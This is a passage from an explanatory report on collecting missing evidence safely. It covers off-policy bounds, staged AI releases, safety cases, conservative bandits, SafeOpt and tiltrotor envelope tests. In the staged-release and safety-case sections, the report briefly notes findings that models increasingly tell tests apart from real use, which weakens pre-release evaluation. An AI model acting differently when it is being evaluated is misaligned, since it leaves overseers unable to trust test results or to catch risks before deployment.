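where π₀ is the old policy and the sum covers only untried actions. Suppose outcomes run from −1 to 1, and the new policy picks an untried tool in 5% of tasks where the old one picks a tried tool. The untried tool adds between −0.05 and 0.05 to the comparison. If the rest of the comparison favors the new policy by 0.03, it could be anywhere from 0.02 worse to 0.08 better.

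Li also used 1,930 public tasks in which a program had to choose the right function or abstain. In the runs with untried functions, the range of possible differences between a learned policy and the old text-matching policy had an average width of 0.13. Making the learned policy abstain wherever it would have used an untried function widened the range to 0.21, because the old policy still used those functions and their unknown values no longer canceled. Keeping the old policy's choice in those cases, the remedy described earlier, eliminated the range. But with only 57 to 132 tasks in each test set, Li could not certify an improvement in any of the 15 public runs.

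Caution didn't reliably improve safety either. In the office simulation with unreliable information, Li tested a version that acted only when it had at least five similar records and its predictions agreed well enough. It acted on 44% of tasks instead of 73%, and its success rate fell from 58% to 38%. Unsafe outcomes rose from 0.50% to 0.62% of all tasks. Outdated approvals caused some of the risk, and checking whether predictions agreed didn't reliably detect them.

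These results concern single choices. An agent that uses several tools in sequence changes the situations it faces later, so it also has the coverage problems of long tasks.

### Releasing a system in stages

Governments and companies often have to decide about new AI systems before they have good evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The report also finds that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

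Releasing a system to a limited group first can reveal faults that testing missed. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 sessions. A test of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of finding it. A limited release with 100,000 sessions would produce about ten cases, enough for the developer to notice the fault, while a full release with ten million would produce about 1,000. Real users also make requests that testers didn't think of.

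But a limited release mainly provides evidence about the users and permissions it included. If an agent that can only read files completes 30,000 tasks without causing harm, its rate of harm on such tasks is probably below one in 10,000. Those tasks don't show what it would do with permission to send payments. They may show that it understands instructions and notices its own mistakes, which would also help with wider permissions. Someone still has to argue that those habits will carry over, just as someone has to judge whether outcomes vary smoothly beyond the recorded cases.

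Vetted researchers may use a system responsibly, but the developer chose them because it expected them to. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how the general public would use the system, though it is much better evidence of how other researchers who would pass the same checks would use it.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes using such checks to decide who gets access. The scheme has three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A regulator or standards body would decide who may use the systems in each tier, and users in the upper two would have to agree to be traceable and accountable. Traceable use would also give the developer better records of what wider access leads to. According to the paper, publishing a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make it work, removes the controls that remain after a hosted release. A developer that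 hosts the model can withdraw access if a stage goes badly, but it can't recall published copies.

### What a safety case has to argue

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. For the file-reading agent, the claim might be that it rarely causes harm when it can only read, and the evidence would be the 30,000 tasks. Extending the claim to payments would require either new evidence or an explicit argument that the old evidence applies.

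*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) argues mainly that an assistant with safeguards keeps expected harm below a chosen threshold. The argument depends heavily on its assumptions, including that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. The finding that models can increasingly tell the two apart makes that assumption harder to defend.

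Their developer therefore continues testing after release. In the example, the developer has a month to correct a problem, so it must show that risk will stay below the threshold for at least the next month. If risk might not stay below the threshold for that long, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Lee and colleagues also note that people often discover what a model can do only after training or deployment, so the original safety case may omit an important risk. They add that when a company builds on another firm's model, that firm may change the model without notice, leaving the company with evidence about an earlier version. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that methods for building safety cases for the most advanced systems are still at an early stage, and treats it as an open question whether they suit a technology that changes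 so quickly.

Many safety cases for AI are arguments that the new system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Lee and colleagues point out that the old system may never have been formally certified either. The developer then needs good records of both systems, and has to show that they faced similar situations.

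## Collecting the missing evidence within a safety limit

To test an action the system avoids, an operator can decide beforehand how much performance the system may lose and let it experiment only within that limit. Researchers call this *conservative exploration*.

### A budget for trials

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their condition is that after every round t,

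total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward per round and α is the share the company is willing to risk. The budget is the difference between the two sides. Each round of the baseline adds αμ₀ to it, and each trial of an action with average reward μ changes it by μ − (1 − α)μ₀.

Suppose the internet provider sets α at 0.05. Restarting cures 60% of faults, so each restart adds 0.03 cures to the budget. A reinstall that might never work could use up 0.57, which takes 19 restarts to save. The software can therefore reinstall for one fault in 20. More generally, if m of the first t rounds are trials that may earn nothing, the condition is

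(t − m)μ₀ ≥ (1 − α)tμ₀, so m ≤ αt

Collecting the 150 reinstalls needed in the earlier example therefore takes about 3,000 faults, or a month at 100 faults a day. The wait is much shorter if the provider has good reason to think that reinstalling cures at least half of faults.

| Share the provider will risk (α) | Faults needed if reinstalling may never work | Faults needed if reinstalling cures at least 50% |
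|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,000 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 500 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 250 |

The trials themselves can supply this reason. Suppose that after 1,000 faults the software has reinstalled 50 times and cured the fault in 35 of them. The lower bound on the cure rate, valid however often the provider checks, is then 0.36. Even if that bound never improved, the provider would need only about 1,200 faults to complete all 150 reinstalls, because it no longer has to allow for every reinstall failing.

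Wu and colleagues build this into an algorithm called Conservative UCB. In each round it picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, then uses lower bounds to calculate the smallest budget that could remain after taking it. If that figure is at least zero, it takes the action. Otherwise it uses the baseline, which adds to the budget. The lower-bound rule in the router example never got past ten trials of reinstalling, but here every restart adds to the budget for another reinstall.

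### What the limit costs

A simpler plan is to run only the baseline until the budget could cover the most an ordinary exploring algorithm might lose. If that loss could reach 300 cures, the provider would need 10,000 restarts before its first trial. Wu and colleagues show that this plan can multiply regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 33 in this example, whereas Conservative UCB only adds an amount to it. They also prove that some such addition is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the provider has to meet the condition only at the end.

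The limit is a share of total reward, so the permitted loss grows as the system runs. After a million faults, the provider could have 30,000 fewer cures than if it had always restarted. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that a system can meet such a condition while its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The condition protects against a large loss relative to the baseline but doesn't ensure that the system learns anything.

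A provider might prefer a fixed allowance, such as 15 cures in total however long the software runs. The same paper reports that if the baseline always takes the same action and the system sees only the outcomes of its own choices, a fixed allowance leads in the worst case to regret proportional to the number of rounds. The allowance permits only a fixed number of risky trials, and detecting a small advantage can take more.

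Collecting the missing evidence within a safety limit is much easier when the baseline already randomizes. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) uses a baseline that gives every action some chance of being chosen, and limits the expected total loss relative to that baseline to logarithmic growth in the number of rounds. Running such a baseline also produces useful records of every action.

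Some versions apply the limit to each round separately. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every chosen action to earn at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward. The system can't use earlier gains to offset a risky trial, and *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) notes that this rules out free exploration. With α at 0.05, the provider could reinstall only if the expected cure rate were at least 57%, but its ten trials show only that the rate is at least 11%. It would again be unable to test reinstalling unless it could learn about it from other repairs. If the limit applied instead to the average reward over a random choice of repair, the software could still reinstall for a random 5% of faults.

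How strict the limit is also depends on how outcomes are scored. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee study a version based on costs, in which the system's cost may be at most 1 + α times the baseline's. If the provider counts failures instead of cures, a 5% limit lets the failure rate rise from 40% to 42%. The cure rate can then fall from 60% to only 58%, compared with 57% under the original limit. Running 150 reinstalls that might never work would therefore take 4,500 faults instead of 3,000.

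These limits mostly concern expected rewards, so the actual total can still fall below the limit by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the system actually collects, but assumes that the baseline's reward is known and constant.

*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) applies the condition to whole runs of tasks with several steps. Before trying a new policy, the algorithm uses capped importance weights to calculate a pessimistic value for that policy and for every policy it has run so far. If the total is too low, it runs the baseline instead. The extra regret from these baseline runs grows only logarithmically with the number of runs. However, the guarantee requires policies to overlap enough that records from one are informative about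 another, which is hard to achieve in long tasks.

### Choosing which records to collect

A safety limit restricts how much a system can experiment, so it matters which actions it tries. Companies often follow the current policy most of the time and choose actions at random the rest of the time, like the randomized recommendations described earlier. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) shows that this method is safe but usually wastes some of the permitted exploration.

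In one example, the current policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. A company requires the data-collecting policy to earn at least 80% of the current policy's reward, whatever the actions' true rewards are. If only C gave any reward, the data-collecting policy would have to choose C at least 80% as often as the current policy does. The same reasoning applies to A and B, so the minimum probabilities for A, B and C are 8%, 24% and 48%.

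That leaves 20% to assign. Zhu and Kveton's water-filling method gives it to the least common actions. It raises A from 8% to 24%, then raises both A and B to 26%. They prove that no other policy within the limit can give its least common action a higher probability.

| Policy | A | B | C | Decisions needed for 150 records of each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1,500 |
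| Current policy 80% of the time, random otherwise | 14.7% | 30.7% | 54.7% | 1,023 |
| As many random choices as the limit allows | 20.5% | 31.5% | 48% | 732 |
| Water-filling | 26% | 26% | 48% | 577 |

Earlier evidence about the rewards can allow more exploration. In another example, the current policy chooses one action 80% of the time, and the company wants to keep 90% of the policy's reward. If the evidence suggests that the common action is about twice as good as the less common one, Zhu and Kveton's method, SafeOD, raises the less common action's probability from 20% to 33%. If the common action seems to be only half as good, SafeOD chooses each action half the time. Simply mixing the current policy with random choices raises the less common action's probability to 23% in both cases.

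The researchers also tested SafeOD on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The actions were 100 images, and one randomly chosen digit earned a reward. They compared SafeOD with the same simple mixture and with a design that ignored safety. The mixture always stayed within the limit, but its data were the least informative and led to the worst choices afterwards. The design that ignored safety did slightly better than SafeOD but could break the limit by a wide margin.

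This suggests that a safety limit can be met with little loss of information. But the researchers drew the current policy at random, so it wasn't especially good, and departing from it sacrificed little reward. A company whose current policy was already strong would have less room to explore. SafeOD's guarantee also depends on whether the range of possible rewards inferred from earlier evidence is correct.

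### Data for evaluating one policy

If a company already has a particular policy in mind, it can collect data specifically to evaluate it. The obvious way is to run that policy, but this is often inefficient. Suppose a policy uses two repairs equally often. The time saved by one has a standard deviation of one minute, while for the other it is five minutes. The best estimate for a given number of trials comes from using each repair in proportion to

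π(a) · σ(a)

where π(a) is how often the policy uses the repair and σ(a) is its standard deviation. That means five trials of the variable repair for each trial of the other, and about 31% fewer trials overall than if the company simply ran the policy.

In *SaVeR*, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) combine this idea with a safety budget. Their algorithm estimates the standard deviations as it goes and runs the baseline whenever the budget falls below zero. In multi-step tasks, it also favors actions that lead to states with uncertain rewards. They tested it on an 11-action problem, film ratings from MovieLens, a small decision tree and a grid. It gave more accurate estimates than a method that runs the target policy whenever the budget allows. On the first two problems, it also beat SEPEC, an earlier safe method. All the methods stayed within the limit, but the others ran the baseline more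 than necessary.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that safe data collection is sometimes unavoidably inefficient. In their example, the baseline action has a safety value of 0.5, a second action has a slightly higher value, and a third has a value of zero and rewards that vary far more than those of the other two. If the target policy uses all three equally, the best plan without the safety limit would spend about 89% of trials on the unsafe third action. With α at 0.05, the limit allows at most about 14%, so the company can still get an equally accurate estimate, but it needs about six times as many trials.

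### Expanding a known safe region

Many systems have settings that vary continuously, such as a robot's speed or a transmitter's power. An engineer can start with settings known to be safe and gradually test others nearby. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known algorithm for this. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that it needs a safe starting set and a known limit, L, on how quickly safety can change. It certifies a new setting if

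lower bound at a tested setting − L × distance ≥ safety limit

Suppose the measured safety at setting 10 is at least 0.8, the limit is 0.5, and safety changes by at most 0.1 per unit. The settings from 7 to 13 are then certified as safe, so the engineer can test setting 13.

| Setting tested | Lower bound on its safety | Settings certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 13 |
| 13 | 0.70 | 15 |
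| 15 | 0.60 | 16 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 16.2 |

The steps get smaller as safety approaches the limit. SafeOpt also has to find a good setting, so it keeps two lists of certified settings: those that might perform best and those that might enlarge the safe region. It tests whichever setting on the two lists has the most uncertain value. It estimates the values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a smooth curve and gives a margin of uncertainty at each point.

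The guarantee depends on the assumption about L. If safety could actually change by 0.2 per unit, it might be as low as 0.2 at setting 13, far below the limit. A more cautious assumption of 0.3 per unit would restrict the first step to one unit. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* notes that some popular versions of SafeOpt calculate the safe region without a bound on how fast safety can change, so their safety depends on the Gaussian process being accurate outside the tested settings.

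The algorithm can't cross an unsafe gap to reach a safe region beyond it. Suppose settings between 17 and 20 are unsafe, but setting 22 is safe and the best of all. Any step long enough to certify setting 22 from below would also certify the unsafe settings in between, which can't happen if the assumption is correct. More tests below the gap don't help, so *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) aims only for the best setting in the largest region that the algorithm can safely reach from its starting point. If there are several settings to adjust, there may be a safe route around the gap. The engineer could also start a second region at setting 22 if someone else had evidence that it was safe.

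Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, describe where this process ends when actions have lasting effects. Their model gives a set of possible next states for every action, and an action counts as safe only if the system could stay safe from every state in that set. Data from safe actions narrow the sets, so more actions count as safe and the safe zone grows. Growth stops when the zone can't expand without a better model and the model can't improve without data from outside the zone.

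They prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it are informative about what happens outside. In practice, this requires assuming that similar actions in similar states have similar results. On standard control tasks, their method reached its final zone within a few rounds without breaking a safety constraint. The theory assumes that each action always has the same result in a given state and that the starting model never leaves out the true one.

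Other recent methods keep the same basic requirements. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still needs at least one safe starting point and tests only certified settings. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adjusts its safety margin according to how often tests break the limit. If the target is one violation in 20 tests, each violation moves the adjustment 19 times as far as a safe test moves it back. This could correct a poorly chosen margin, but because the method learns partly from violations, it suits only systems that can survive them.

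### Flight tests of a simulated tiltrotor

Aircraft developers use a similar process to establish a flight envelope, the range of speeds and angles at which an aircraft can fly safely. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong et al., 2025) tested an automated version on a simulation of the XV-15, an experimental aircraft whose rotors tilt forward after takeoff. The change from hovering to forward flight is risky because airflow around the rotors and body is hard to predict.

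The aircraft had to keep its flight path within 15 degrees of level and stay above a minimum speed, which rose from 5 to 50 meters per second as the rotors tilted. The researchers started with a small region of flight conditions in which a backup controller could keep the aircraft safe. In each round, they ran short flights that began near the edge of the certified region. The aircraft flew with random control inputs while well inside the region, and a safety controller took over near the edge. The researchers used the new data to enlarge the region for the next round.

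After 20 rounds, the certified region covered 51.6% of the true safe region, and every flight had been safe. The 430 flights lasted one second each, so certifying about half of the safe region took about seven minutes of flying. The method had not yet certified the rest, although it was also safe.

The researchers could calculate that percentage only because they had the simulator's exact equations. With a real aircraft, they wouldn't know how much of the safe region was missing. The simulator also let them begin each flight in any condition they chose, but a real aircraft would have to fly to that condition first. The guarantee depended on a limit on how quickly the aircraft's behavior could change. They estimated that limit from existing XV-15 flight data, which wouldn't be available for a completely new design.

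### Learning only the limits that matter

An operator may not need to know the whole safe region. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) start with a policy someone wants to use and ask which of its actions a safety rule must block. They prove that, in each state from which the system can still stay safe, the rule only needs to allow the safe action closest to the policy's choice and block every unsafe action that is at least as close. They call these unsafe actions the critical set.

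Suppose a motor controller has a target speed of 8 and picks the allowed speed closest to it, but speeds above 6 lead to failure. The safety rule must allow 6 and block everything above 6 up to 10, because those speeds are at least as close to 8 as 6 is. It doesn't matter whether the rule allows 12 or blocks 2, since the controller would choose neither.

When this was tested on a simple simulated hovering vehicle, the learned rule still missed 43% of the safe state-action pairs after 196 steps. Even so, the vehicle's actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the control range on average, and by 10% at most. When the policy chose actions completely at random, the rule had to learn nearly all of the safe pairs.

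The result partly addresses the concern about unexplored regions. If the tiltrotor's planned flights all lie within the certified half of its envelope, the other half may not matter. But the critical set depends on the policy. A better policy may choose actions near limits that the old one never approached, and the operator would then need new evidence about those limits.

The vehicle also learned partly from failures. It entered a failure state four times during training, and the researchers reset it each time. Massiani and colleagues show that following the intended policy is enough to find the critical limits, but only when a few failures are acceptable.

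### Simulators, outside records and small trials

A simulator lets engineers try dangerous actions without harming anyone. If the simulator is accurate enough, a system can learn in it without needing safe exploration in the real world. But Yang and colleagues note that perfect simulators are rare in fields such as robotics and autonomous driving, where the physics is complicated and data for specific tasks are scarce.

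Suppose the provider simulates 10,000 reinstalls and 7,000 of them cure the fault. The 95% lower bound on the simulator's cure rate is 0.688. If that rate is within five percentage points of the real one, the real rate is at least 0.638, and reinstalling passes the 60% threshold. If the error could be ten points, the bound drops to 0.588, and reinstalling doesn't pass. More simulated trials would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the simulator's possible error.

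Another operator may already have tried the action. Suppose a second provider has reinstalled firmware on thousands of routers and cured 70% of faults. If a third of its routers are a new model with a 90% cure rate, the rate for the older ones is 60%, no better than restarting. The overall figure would mislead a provider that owns only older routers. That provider can correct for router model if the records include it, but not for a difference that nobody recorded.

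A small trial on the provider's own routers avoids both problems, but its losses are real, and it can easily miss rare failures.

| Source | What it can certify | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Performance in simulation, minus the largest possible error | Someone knows how large the error could be |
| Another operator's records | Performance on similar cases | No unrecorded difference affects the outcome |
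| Small random trial | Average performance on the kinds of cases it included | Later cases will be similar |

The sources work best together. Even if a simulator or another operator's records can't certify that reinstalling is better, they may show that it cures at least half of faults. With α at 0.05, the provider could then collect 150 real trials over 500 faults instead of 3,000. If the assumption were wrong, the provider could break its 5% limit during the trial, but it would find out from its own results and could stop.

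### When a loss can't be earned back

All these budgets assume that later success can make up for losses. That is reasonable when routers stay faulty a little longer or people skip videos, but not when someone dies or a power plant is destroyed. Even if an operator gives such an outcome a very low score, the average can look acceptable when the risk is not. Spreading trials out doesn't reduce their total risk either.

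Sometimes the missing evidence isn't worth the risk of collecting it. Suppose a new furnace setting has a 10% chance of saving a factory $200,000 over the furnace's remaining life, but testing it has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the furnace, at a cost of $50 million. The test has an expected gain of at most $20,000 and an expected loss of $50,000, so the factory should keep the old setting, even though it may be giving up a real improvement. If the possible saving were $2 million, the expected gain would rise to $200,000 and the test would be worth running.

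That calculation needs an estimate of the chance of disaster, which is hard to get for an action that nobody has tried. If the true chance were one in 100, the expected loss would be $500,000, and the test would be a mistake even with the larger saving. The calculation also leaves out who bears the risk. The test could hurt workers near the furnace, while the savings go to the owner.

Engineers can sometimes make a loss recoverable before they run any trials. If an interrupted installation permanently disables one router in 100, the provider could store a second copy of the old firmware on each device, so that a failed router restarts from the copy. If this rescues 99% of the routers that would otherwise be lost, the chance of losing at least one in 150 reinstalls falls from about 78% to about 1.5%. The provider can test the rescue procedure by deliberately interrupting installations on spare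 routers.
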